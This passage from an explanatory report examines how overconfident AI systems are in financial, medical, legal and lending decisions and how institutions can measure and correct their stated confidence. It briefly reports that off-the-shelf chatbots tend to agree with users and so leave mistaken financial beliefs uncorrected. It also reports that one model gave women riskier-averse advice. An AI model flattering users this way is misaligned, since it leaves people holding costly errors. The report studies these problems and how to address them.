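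For each simulated year, the researchers chose messages by a respondent of similar age, income and employment status, and replaced the respondent's figures with the simulated person's. GPT-5.2 answered the messages, and a second model converted its answer into dollar amounts for spending, saving and four types of asset. The researchers then drew random changes in income, employment and market returns, which determined the person's situation the following year.

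Life-cycle theory is the standard economic account of how people should save and invest to keep their spending fairly steady throughout life. By that standard, GPT-5.2's advice would improve most respondents' finances. A third of respondents owned no stocks, but over 99% of the simulated people invested in stocks at some point. More than 20% of respondents at every age had less than $10,000 in financial wealth, while nearly everyone who followed the advice had substantial savings by age 30.

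The advice was weaker on details. When simulated people lost their jobs, their spending fell by about half even if they had savings to draw on. About 30% of the recommended saving rates were multiples of 10%, which suggests rules of thumb more than calculation. Both problems shrank when the researchers replaced the respondents' messages with a detailed request listing the person's finances and the economic assumptions. Gemini 3 Flash gave similar advice.

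The outcome also depended on who had written the messages.

| Authors of the messages | Difference in wealth at age 60 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | −4.1% | Risky assets made up a share 3.48 points lower |
| People with low financial literacy, compared with high | −4.1% | Risky assets made up a share 2.35 points lower |
| People who had never asked AI for financial advice, compared with those who had | −5.7% | Lower savings |

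Each estimate has a margin of error of about three points. To find out why women received different advice, the researchers took messages that did not mention the author's gender and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. The model recommended a risky share 0.92 points lower for messages written by women, whichever label they carried. The label "woman" lowered it by another 0.54 points, whoever had written the message. About a third of the difference came from how the model treated identical messages. The model may have been reproducing a stereotype or reasonably inferring the person's risk tolerance.

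The researchers could detect these differences because they gave both groups the same job losses and market returns. A real saver sees only one outcome and cannot tell how much they would have earned if they had worded their question differently.

### Cautious advice can still be overconfident

A study from King's Business School, published in the *Journal of Corporate Finance*, compared nine language models with 190 professional advisers. Each model and adviser chose one of seven portfolios for each of ten fictional wealthy clients. Most of the models recommended safer portfolios than the advisers did, and they responded less to differences between clients. The extra caution did little to reduce long-term volatility.

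The most cautious version's recommendation would turn £100,000 into an estimated £189,100 over 20 years, 18% less than the average human recommendation. A 1% annual adviser fee would remove almost all of that difference, and with a fee above 1.03% the client would be better off with the cautious version. Some newer models, however, recommended more risk than the advisers, and one version of GPT-5.2 closely matched the overall pattern of the advisers' choices.

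These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Choukhmane and colleagues, whose simulated savers held more stocks than the survey respondents did, because the two studies used different standards. Choukhmane and colleagues compared the advice with what ordinary people own, while the other study used what advisers recommend to wealthy clients. The advisers are also an imperfect standard, because they tended to project their own investment preferences onto their clients.

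Neither study measured calibration. Cautious advice can still be overconfident, because the risk a portfolio carries is separate from how sure the adviser is that it suits the client. Suppose a chatbot advises young savers to put most of their pension in bonds and gives a 95% probability that this suits them. If it suits only half of them, the advice is cautious but overconfident by 45 percentage points. A chatbot that recommends a risky portfolio is well calibrated if it gives an accurate range of possible losses.

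Both studies also used hypothetical clients, so they don't show how much money anyone has lost by following overconfident advice. Measuring such losses would require a record of the confidence the system stated, proof that the customer acted on the advice and an estimate of what the customer would have done otherwise.

### Confidence and the size of a bet

Confidence matters in finance partly because it affects how much people invest. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied how a model's confidence affects its users, although its questions were not about finance. Five models answered 10,000 yes/no questions that required reasoning from facts about people, places and other topics. Their average confidence was between 86% and 95%, but they got only 35% to 73% right, and each model's confidence exceeded its accuracy by 22 to 59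 percentage points. For people who answered a sample of the questions, the gap was 4 points, with 66% of answers right. All five models are now old, so the size of their gap is a poor guide to that of current models.

In a second experiment, people answered a question, saw the answer from one of the three most accurate models and could then revise their own answer and confidence. Seeing the model's answer raised their accuracy by roughly 6 to 7 points. It also raised their overconfidence by 4.2 points, or by 7.6 points if they saw the model's stated confidence too. Showing the confidence figure did not significantly improve accuracy. When the model's confidence was between 80% and 90%, its answers raised people's overconfidence by 13 to 16 points without making them more accurate.

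Sun and colleagues use an economic model to show that people can end up worse off even when their answers improve, because overconfidence leads them to invest too much. For example, suppose an investor can repeatedly place a bet that either doubles the stake or loses it. To maximize long-run growth, the Kelly rule is to stake a share 2q − 1 of one's money each time, where q is the chance of winning. If a chatbot's tips win 60% of the time, the investor should stake 20%. But if the chatbot's stated win rate is 80%, an investor who believes it will stake 60%.

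Over ten bets with six wins, $10,000 grows to about $12,200 with the smaller stake and shrinks to about $4,300 with the larger one, even though the tips are identical. The investor who loses more than half the money has still seen most of the tips succeed, so they may not suspect that the confidence figure caused the loss.

Ordinary chatbots also do little to correct mistaken financial beliefs that users already hold. Zaino's *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI* describes research on such misconceptions by Eric So of MIT and his colleagues. An off-the-shelf chatbot had about the same effect as a text box that asked people to reflect on their belief, partly because such chatbots tend to agree with their users. A chatbot designed to challenge the misconceptions changed people's beliefs much more, and the change lasted.

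### Forecasts and figures that can be checked

A forecast with a range or a probability is much easier to test than a recommendation. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (2024) describes a test in which researchers gave GPT-4 the past monthly returns of randomly chosen stocks and asked it to forecast the next month. They collected about 10,000 forecasts, each with a range meant to contain the actual return 80% of the time. GPT-4's ranges were miscalibrated, but much less so than those of company executives in earlier surveys. The executives' 80% ranges contained the actual market return only 36% of the time.

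Nine independent forecasts, which take nine months to collect at one a month, are enough to expose ranges as poor as the executives'. By the same standard, the earlier example requires 155 years of returns. If four or fewer of the nine ranges contain the outcome, the tester can reject the claim that 80% of such ranges do. Forecasts for nine stocks in the same month would be weaker evidence, because stock prices tend to rise and fall together.

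Newer models also give ranges that are too narrow, at least outside finance. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, asked several models to estimate unfamiliar quantities and give ranges that were 99% certain to contain the true value. On average, only 65% of the ranges contained it.

Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, provide another test with clear outcomes. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested language models on questions from one such market, Kalshi, which cover finance and other subjects. The models' average confidence was between 74% and 82%, but they were right only 65% to 69% of the time. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting was at least 90% confident in 104 forecasts, about 35% of its total, but only 33.7% of those 104 were right.

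That last result needs confirmation. If GPT-5.2's overall accuracy was also at least 65%, it must have been right on about 82% or more of the forecasts it made with less confidence. Anyone who trusted its more confident forecasts over the others would then have chosen the less accurate group.

Company filings allow a more direct check, because the correct figure is in the document or can be calculated from it. In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) tested three open models with 8 to 9 billion parameters on about 6,100 questions about the filings of large US companies. Wang measured confidence by sampling consistency, comparing each model's first answer with eight further attempts at the same question. Even when all eight agreed with the first answer, it was wrong 15% to 23% of the time.

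The most common errors in this group were calculation errors, where the model found the right numbers but used them incorrectly. In 11% to 12% of cases, the answer was the right size but had the wrong sign, which can turn a profit into a loss. Token probabilities and the model's judgment of whether its answer was true were both poor at separating right from wrong among these consistent answers, with AUROCs of 0.55 to 0.63. A classifier that used the model's internal activations reached 0.68 to 0.77, but outside users of commercial models cannot run one. Wang did not test larger models, and estimates that the automatic grading was wrong for 4% to 6% of answers.

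Stated confidence can be just as unreliable on company documents. *Automated Analysis of Sustainability Reports* (2025) tested whether models could identify which activities in a company's report fall under the EU's classification of sustainable investments. The expected calibration error was about 0.40 for Llama 4 and as high as 0.684 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which found the largest share of the relevant activities. Users cannot rely on confidence figures this inaccurate, whether they are too high or too low.

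An analyst can find errors in an AI's figures by checking the company's filing, and a saver can check a tax rule by looking it up. But if the analyst trusts a wrong figure and builds a forecast on it, later investment results will not reveal the mistake, because they depend on many other things.

### Loans that a bank refuses

Lending falls between these cases. A borrower either repays or defaults, so the outcome is clear, but one outcome is weak evidence of whether the predicted probability was right. A company with a 12% chance of default will usually repay, so a model that put the risk at 2% will usually look correct.

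Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbabilityBench*, avoid this problem by inventing companies whose true default probability they can calculate. Models read a short memo about each company and estimate the probability of default. The researchers score the estimate q against the true probability p with a measure called KL divergence:

KL = p × ln(p / q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) / (1 − q))

The error score is zero when the estimate is exactly right. In one memo, a healthcare company has a 12.3% chance of default. An estimate of 10% would score 0.003, and an estimate of 2% would score 0.126, more than 40 times as much. Of the 16 models tested, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest average error on credit risk, although more expensive models were not consistently better. The score doesn't show whether a model's estimates are too high or too low, so these results don't show which models are overconfident.

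*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) evaluates a specialized credit model whose results a language model explains in writing. The credit model's calibration error was 0.117, more than twice the 0.05 limit its developers had set. It was overconfident in the low-probability range, where most applications fall. Its probabilities determine whether the loan officer sees a high, moderate or low risk rating, so the language model may fluently explain a wrong rating.

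Lenders can often correct errors in a model's predicted probabilities if they know which borrowers repaid. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed rates. *Calibration Meets Reality* (2025) reports results for three common types of prediction model on a public set of German credit records. Adjusting the probabilities after training reduced ECE by 76% for XGBoost, 77% to 82% for neural networks, and less than 2% for random forests.

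A bank can only see whether applicants repay if it lends to them. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan and the bank accepts the 600 with the lowest predicted risk. The model predicts that 5% of them, or 30 people, will default, and 30 do, so its predictions look perfectly calibrated in the bank's records. For the 400 refused applicants, the model predicted a default rate of 30%, but the true rate would have been 15%. The bank cannot see this error because it never lent to those applicants.

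The mistake costs the bank money as well as harming the applicants. If each repaid loan earns $500 and each default loses $2,000, the model's predictions imply that lending to the refused group would have lost $100,000, when it would have earned $50,000.

The bank could test the model by lending to a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse. By the sample-size formula for checking answers, about 50 loans would be enough to distinguish a 30% default rate from a 15% one. If the model is right, the test would cost the bank about $12,500. The bank would have to wait to see which borrowers default, and a recession during that time could push up defaults across the whole sample, so a reliable test would need more loans, spread over several years.

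## How can a hospital, law firm or bank test a system it cannot see inside?

A hospital, law firm or bank can measure an AI system's overconfidence by having experts grade a random sample of its answers to the institution's own cases. A few hundred graded answers are enough to replace the system's confidence figures with measured ones and to decide which answers people should review. The results stay valid only while the model and the cases remain much the same.

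### A test procedure

1. Draw cases at random from recent work, including those that looked easy. If a rare type of case matters most, draw extra cases of that type and give each one less weight in the overall result.
2. Run the system on every case with the wording and settings that staff would use. Save the answer, the stated confidence, the date and the model version before anyone knows the outcome, and don't show the answers to the staff handling the case.
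3. Have two experts grade each answer without seeing the confidence, and ask a third to settle disagreements.
4. Tabulate accuracy by stated confidence and by type of case, using types chosen in advance.
5. Repeat the test with new cases after every model update.

If staff don't see the system's answers, a wrong diagnosis cannot affect treatment or enter the record that the experts later use for grading. Hiding the system's confidence from graders prevents them from marking a vague answer generously because it came with "97%". Testers need to choose the types of case in advance because, out of twenty, one or two will probably look bad by chance.

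Experts who grade a system's answers make mistakes too. If they wrongly reject 5% of right answers, a system that is right 97% of the time will seem right only about 92% of the time. Grading is least reliable when it calls for fine judgments. In *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues, 2026), two radiologists and a senior trainee rated how serious the consequences of wrong answers would be, and their agreement was barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.02, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Written criteria and a simple right-or-wrong decision should produce more consistent grades.

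Experts grade different things in each sector. A law firm should record invented cases, false quotations and misstated holdings separately. A bank can immediately grade figures taken from a company filing, but it has to wait to see whether borrowers repay before it can grade predictions of default. A hospital should include some cases without a confirmed diagnosis, because grading only confirmed ones would bias the sample.

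### An example with 300 answers

Suppose a hospital grades 300 answers and sorts them into two groups by stated confidence.

| Average stated confidence | Answers | Right answers | Measured accuracy | 95% interval | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 240 | 204 | 85% | 80% to 89% | 12 |
| 88% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 57% to 80% | 18 |
| All (95.2%) | 300 | 246 | 82% | 77% to 86% | 13.2 |

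The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 18, or 13.2 points. It equals the overall overconfidence because the system is overconfident in both groups. Luck cannot plausibly explain a gap this large. A system that was right 97% of the time would make about seven errors in 240 answers, and this one made 36.

Answers with higher confidence were right more often, so the confidence figures contain some information, but not much. The AUROC is 0.58 if each group counts as a single confidence level.

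Sorting the answers by type of case can show whether accuracy differs between types. Perhaps 180 of the 240 high-confidence answers concerned routine cases, and 162 of those (90%) were right, while the other 60 concerned complex cases, and 42 of those (70%) were right. The same "97%" would then be less reliable for a complex case than for a routine one. With only 60 complex cases, the true accuracy for that group could be anywhere from 57% to 80%, so the hospital should grade more of them before relying on the 70% figure.

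The test will take two graders a total of 100 hours if each spends ten minutes on each of 300 answers. Tests after an update can use fewer answers if the aim is only to detect a large decline. By the earlier sample-size formula, about 91 new answers from the high-confidence group would be enough to detect a fall in accuracy from 85% to 75%.

### Replacing stated figures with measured ones

The simplest correction, called histogram binning, is to replace the stated confidence with the measured accuracy from the table. Staff would then read "97%" as 85% and "88%" as 70%. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) describes isotonic regression as a more flexible version, which learns the boundaries between groups from the data and requires that measured accuracy never fall as stated confidence rises.

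Other methods fit a smooth curve instead of separate groups, so they need fewer graded answers. Temperature scaling uses one adjustable number, T:

log(v / (1 − v)) = (1 / T) × log(c / (1 − c))

where c is the stated confidence and v is the corrected figure. With T = 2, a stated 97% becomes 85% and a stated 88% becomes 73%, close to the 85% and 70% that the hospital measured. Platt scaling adds a second adjustable number, which raises or lowers all the figures together. It then has the same form as Li and Steyvers' model of how people learn to interpret an AI's confidence, except that a computer fits the numbers to graded answers.

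*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) tested four recalibration methods on a decision model called Laya to measure how many graded answers each needs. Temperature scaling needed 10 graded answers for each type of decision to cut calibration error by more than 35% from its published level, while Platt scaling needed 20, histogram binning 40 and isotonic regression 80. Platt scaling overtook temperature scaling at 40 answers per type, and at 320 its error was 0.046, compared with 0.078 for temperature scaling.

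These numbers come from one product and may not apply to a chatbot. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites research in which about 50 graded examples from the new setting restored most of a model's calibration. But in the code-revision study, temperature scaling was generally ineffective, while the other three methods gave similar results. An institution should therefore try at least two methods and compare them on answers it did not use to fit them. Histogram binning would seem to remove all the error on the 300 answers that produced the table, because it copies each group's measured accuracy.

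Like subtracting a fixed number of points, these methods correct what "97%" means but cannot find the 36 wrong answers among those marked 97%.

### Setting a threshold for review

An institution can use the corrected figures in the earlier rule that checking saves money when the chance of error exceeds the cost of a check divided by the loss from an error. Suppose a bank gets the same test results for a system that sorts customer complaints. If a check costs $50 and an uncorrected error costs $250, the threshold is 20%.

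The system's stated confidence implies error rates of 3% for the 240 more confident answers and 12% for the 60 less confident ones. Both are below the 20% threshold, so a bank relying on them would review nothing. The measured rates are 15% and 30%, so the bank should review the less confident group. That costs $3,000 and prevents 18 errors that would lose it $4,500 in total. Reviewing the more confident group would cost $12,000 and prevent $9,000 of losses, but the decision not to review it is close, because that group's error rate could be as high as 20%.

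If checking an answer cost a hospital $50 and an error cost it $5,000, its threshold would be 1% and it would need to review all 300 answers. The test would still be useful because it would show that the hospital cannot use the system's stated confidence to save staff time.

Institutions often start from a maximum error rate instead of a cost. Sending the 60 less confident answers to a person, a form of abstention, lowers the error rate among the unreviewed answers from 18% to 15%. If the limit is 5%, no threshold on this system's confidence will meet it. To show with 95% confidence that a group of answers meets a 5% limit, an institution needs 59 graded answers with no errors, or 93 with at most one. It should choose the group using one sample and confirm the error rate with another, because the group that looks best in any sample usually does so partly by chance.

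Some systems, such as those tested in RadLE 2.0, can also decline questions without being given a threshold. The institution should still set its own, because the provider does not know how much harm an error would do at a particular hospital or bank.

### Other signals available from outside

If stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones poorly, an institution can look for a better signal.

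| Signal | What the user needs | Cost per question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The model's text | One request | Often high whether the answer is right or wrong |
| Sampling consistency | The model's text | About ten requests | A model can repeat the same error |
| Agreement between models | Access to several models | One request per model | Different models share errors |
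| Token probabilities | An interface that exposes them | Usually one request | Often hidden, and hard to interpret for long answers |

Stated confidence is the easiest measure to collect, since the model can add a figure to an answer it is already writing. Asking for it afterwards takes a second request but lets the user present the answer as their own, which made the models tested by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues less overconfident. Some commercial interfaces also give outside users a limited number of token probabilities, according to *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026).

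An institution can test whichever signal it chooses in the same way as stated confidence. For example, if a model gives the same answer in nine samples out of ten, the institution can record "90%" and check how often such answers are right.

### Asking the same question several times

*Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with sampling consistency on 94 multiple-choice cases from a Korean ultrasound society. Four models answered each case 20 times and stated their confidence each time. The researchers also tested a hybrid score, which multiplies the share of samples that chose an option by the average confidence stated in those samples. If 12 of 20 samples chose option A with an average confidence of 80%, A scores 0.6 × 80%, or 48%. The highest-scoring option becomes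 the final answer.

| Model | AUROC: stated confidence | AUROC: share of samples | AUROC: hybrid | ECE: stated confidence | ECE: share of samples | ECE: hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.36 |

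The stated confidence in the table is the figure each model gave with its first answer. Gemini 3 Pro was the only model for which sampling consistency was clearly better than stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. For the other three models, the two signals were about equally good, given the small number of cases.

Han and colleagues conclude that the hybrid score is probably the more reliable indicator, but its low calibration error partly results from how it is calculated. The score is the product of two percentages, which is never larger than either of them, so it lowers any model's confidence. This brings an overconfident model's confidence closer to its true accuracy, but would make an underconfident model's calibration worse. The researchers acknowledge that they devised the score after seeing the data, so it needs to be tested on new cases.

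The share of samples ignores how the remaining answers are distributed. An entropy score takes this into account:

score = 1 − H / log₂ k, where H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of samples that chose option i, and k is the number of options. With five options, six samples for A and four for B give a score of 0.58. Six for A, two for B and two for C give 0.41, because the samples are more scattered. In the ultrasound study, this score had a lower calibration error than the plain share for all four models.

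About ten samples per case were enough for stable results. For GPT-4o, ten samples took about one minute of processing and 43,000 tokens per case. For Gemini 3 Pro they took nine minutes and 89,000 tokens. A hospital could shorten the wait by sending the requests at the same time, but it would still pay for all of them.

Earlier research favored sampling more strongly. Han and colleagues cite several studies in which sampling beat stated confidence, including a 2024 comparison on medical diagnosis and treatment using models that are now old. Among newer work, *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found that sampling had about twice the resolution of stated confidence, at about ten times the cost. The study used open models and advises against relying on stated confidence alone to decide which answers to accept.

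*Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) tested whether a model's written reasoning could provide a confidence signal with fewer samples. The method checks whether successive passages of the reasoning move closer in meaning to one of the possible answers. When combined with the model's stated confidence and one other signal, it did better with four samples than sampling consistency did with eight. This held for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on three sets of questions, including one from US medical exams. Stated confidence added little, since it provided information beyond the other signals in only 6 of 18 settings.

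### When a model repeats its mistakes

On hard questions, a model can give the same answer consistently and still often be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions of it. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases. In those cases, its most frequent answer was wrong 48% of the time.

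GPT-4.1 was more consistent than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini but no more accurate, so its consistency was a weaker sign that an answer was right. Ding saw a similar pattern in a small test of Anthropic's models. When Claude Opus 4.7 was at least 80% consistent, it was wrong 36% of the time, compared with 20% for the mid-range Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some of the questions may have had faulty answer keys, which would exaggerate these error rates.

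Part of the consistency came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 kept the same majority answer across orders on only 56% of them, and GPT-4.1 mini on 35%. Both models chose option D too rarely, whatever it contained. An institution that samples a model repeatedly should change the order of any options between samples.

Sampling did not clearly beat the alternatives in this study either. On 50 questions with GPT-4.1 mini, its correlation with correctness was 0.31, compared with 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for a token-probability measure. These differences were well within the margin of error. The model also failed to give a usable confidence figure for 11 of the 50 questions.

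Measuring consistency can still save money. In Ding's simulation, a rule that stops sampling once enough answers agree used an average of 20 samples instead of 50, without making more errors.

### Asking different models

Checking a model's answers against a model from another company can miss errors, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models using HELM, a large public collection of test results. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, at least about double the rate the paper's baselines predicted. More accurate models shared more of their errors.

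When two models tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement can be much weaker evidence that an answer is right. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of questions with four options. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, both would be right on 64% of questions and give the same wrong answer on about 1.3%, so an answer they agreed on would be right 98% of the time. If instead they are both wrong on 12% of questions and choose the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, they are both right on 72% of questions and share a wrong answer on 7.2%. An agreed answer is then right only 91% of the time. Agreement with the second model therefore lowers the user's risk of error from 20% to 9%, rather than to 2%.

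Adding more models helps surprisingly little. If the errors of n models have an average correlation of r, they are worth about as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.59 when small models estimated unfamiliar quantities. At that level, 30 estimates from different models are worth only 1.65 independent ones, and no number of models could be worth more than 1.7.

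The same problem appears in law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but a user could not tell from the vote which model was right.

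Agreement between models can still be a sign that an answer is right. Farajiamiri and colleagues gave 169 multiple-choice radiology questions to 34 models. When the most popular answer was right, a median of 88% of the models had chosen it, compared with 56% when it was wrong. There was only one question on which at least 80% of the models agreed but fewer than 40% were right.

The researchers then gave every model the same report, compiled from a radiology reference source. The average share of models that answered correctly rose from 74% to 81%, and agreement among the models also rose. But the majority answer was right on 149 questions, down from 153, and the models strongly agreed on a wrong answer on three questions, up from one. The shared evidence helped most models but also made them more likely to be wrong on the same questions. A hospital whose AI tools all search the same reference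 source should therefore treat their agreement as weaker evidence that an answer is correct.

*Unanimously Wrong* (2026) proposes a method in which medical models deliberate over several rounds. The method decides whether to abstain from answering based on how the models' agreement formed as well as on the final result.

### Sets of answers with a guaranteed error rate

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one. The user chooses how often the set should contain the right answer, and the method uses graded cases to calculate how large each set must be.

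Suppose a hospital wants 90% of the sets to contain the right diagnosis, and has 300 graded cases in which it asked the model for a diagnosis 20 times. For each case, it calculates a score equal to 1 minus the share of samples that gave the right diagnosis. It then sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at position

(n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

where n is the number of graded cases and α is the permitted error rate. With n = 300 and α = 0.1, this is the 271st score.

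If that score is 0.85, the set for each new patient includes every diagnosis that appears in at least three of the 20 samples (15%). If the model answers "pneumonia" 13 times, "pulmonary embolism" five times and "heart failure" twice, the set contains pneumonia and pulmonary embolism. A doctor can read a set with more than one diagnosis as a warning that the model is unsure, and the hospital can send every such case to a specialist.

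The guarantee that conformal prediction provides does not depend on how the model works or whether its confidence is calibrated. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) tested the method on open and commercial models answering medical multiple-choice questions. It found the method generally robust for identifying overconfident answers, although some commercial models need further study.

The 90% applies to all the sets together, so some kinds of set can fall below it. In 100 cases, 50 sets might contain a single diagnosis, which is right in 42 of them, and the other 50 might contain several diagnoses, which include the right one in 48. The sets would meet the 90% target, but a doctor who trusted the single diagnoses would be wrong 16% of the time.

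The method also cannot add an answer that the model never gives. If the right diagnosis is missing from all 20 samples in 30 or more of the 300 graded cases, the 271st score is 1. The set then includes every possible diagnosis, which makes it useless.

The most important condition is that the graded cases and the new ones are exchangeable, meaning that only chance determines which cases were graded and which came later. A hospital that grades cases in summer and uses the results in flu season breaks this condition, as does a bank that tests a system just before a recession. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) gives more weight to graded cases that resemble the new ones. On a general-knowledge test, when the new questions covered a different subject from the graded ones, its sets of possible answers included the right one more reliably than the standard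 method's did.

The provider can break the condition even if the cases stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, studied two settings that providers may change without retraining a model. Quantization stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory, and sampling temperature controls how varied the output is.

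They tested eight small models on difficult multiple-choice questions, aiming for sets of answers that included the right one 90% of the time. When the settings during testing matched those in use, the sets included it 90.2% of the time. When the settings differed, this fell to 63.9% on average and 50.8% in the worst case. Changing the temperature lowered the rate more than quantization did, and on other questions the effect was sometimes mild or even reversed. The method used token probabilities, which these settings alter directly, so sets based on repeated sampling might react differently.

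Doula and Mühlhäuser suggest a cautious remedy of calibrating the method under every possible setting and using the threshold that gives the largest sets. An outside user can do this only for settings that the provider lets customers change.

### What only the provider can show

An institution can measure how often a system is right on the institution's own cases, but it cannot tell whether the provider will have changed the system by next month. Providers could help by publishing the exact version behind each product, giving notice of changes, and saying when they alter quantization or other settings. They could also make token probabilities available and publish calibration results by subject. With those results, they could include the wording they used to ask the system for its confidence and separately count the questions it declined to answer.

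Much of this would be hard to verify. A provider might say that it trained a model to state accurate confidence, for example with RLCR. A customer could test whether the model's stated confidence is accurate, but not whether the provider trained it that way.

An institution also cannot tell whether published test questions were in the training data. Han and colleagues checked for this by comparing accuracy on cases published before February 2025 with accuracy on later ones. They found no significant difference, but only 22 cases were recent enough. An institution's own confidential cases are a better test, because the model is unlikely to have seen them.

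Institutions can partly protect themselves against unannounced model changes by mixing a few cases with known answers into each week's ordinary requests. These cases run on the same model and settings as that week's real work, so a drop in accuracy on them is a reason to repeat the full test.

### What an individual can do

A patient, a litigant or a lawyer working alone cannot grade 300 answers, but can still use some of these methods. The easiest is to ask the same question three or four times, each time in a new conversation and with different wording. Within a single conversation, earlier answers are part of the model's input, so it may repeat them. Asking a model from another company adds a little more information.

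If the answers to the same question differ, the user knows that at least one is wrong and should look for a better source. If they agree, that is not enough reason to skip a check when an error would be serious.

People who use a system regularly can also keep a record of the answers they check, noting the stated confidence first and then whether the answer was right. Checking every tenth answer, regardless of how it looks, avoids biasing the record. A small law practice that checks two citations a day this way would have about 40 after a month, enough to reveal gross overconfidence.

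## Do oversight rules address overconfident AI?

Oversight rules mostly address overconfident AI indirectly, by making a person responsible for reviewing its output. None of the main rules in medicine, law and finance requires anyone to measure whether a language model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. US bank supervisors come closest, with guidance that banks should compare a model's predictions with actual outcomes, but in 2026 they excluded language models from it.

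### Bank guidance that leaves out language models

From 2011, SR 11-7 was US supervisors' main guidance on banks' models. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* traces it to the 2008 financial crisis, when banks relied on risk models that gave wrong results with high confidence.

The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced SR 11-7 on April 17, 2026. Under the Federal Reserve's new text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, banks generally validate a model before they first use it by assessing its reliability and limits. They also compare the model's outputs with real results ("outcomes analysis"). If the two keep diverging, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model.

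Suppose a credit model predicts that 95% of 2,000 borrowers will repay, but only 92% do. Outcomes analysis would reveal this overconfidence, so it works much like a calibration test. However, the agencies set no measure, sample size or limit. Outcomes analysis also would not reveal errors about applicants the bank refused, because those applicants have no outcomes to compare.

The agencies apply the same principles to models that banks buy. A vendor may withhold its code and data, but the bank can still monitor results and use them to adjust the model's output, for example by subtracting 3 points from the repayment rates above.

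The guidance is not binding, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, compared with the old threshold of $1 billion, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The law firm also notes that the agencies dropped detailed passages on backtesting, which compares past forecasts with results, and on override analysis, which examines cases where staff overruled a model.

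For language models, the most important change is in a footnote. It excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions with some independence, from the guidance because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks are supposed to manage these systems through their general risk controls. In the lending system described earlier, a language model explained the results of a specialized credit model. The guidance would cover the credit model's probabilities but not the explanation that the loan officer reads.

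When the agencies issued the guidance, they also promised to publish a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future", according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). Such a request gathers comments and imposes no rules. It was still only planned in June, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, and the agencies do not appear to have published it by early December. The FDIC did publish its own request, described in FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, but it concerns how the agency examines banks' computer systems and focuses on cybersecurity.

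### What bank examiners now look for

The OCC partly filled the gap on November 4, 2026, with a framework for examiners who assess banks' use of generative and agentic AI. It calls AI "Super Intelligence", the term US federal agencies now use. The framework creates no new duties, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) describes the framework's language as largely permissive, with suggestions of what a bank "may" document or "could" consider.

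The OCC recognizes that ordinary validation may not suit these systems. The same prompt can produce different answers, and a vendor can change the underlying model, so a one-time test may soon be out of date. The National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* reports that the OCC encourages tests for hallucinations, changes in behavior and inconsistent responses to similar prompts. Banks may also want vendors to tell them before making important changes to a model.

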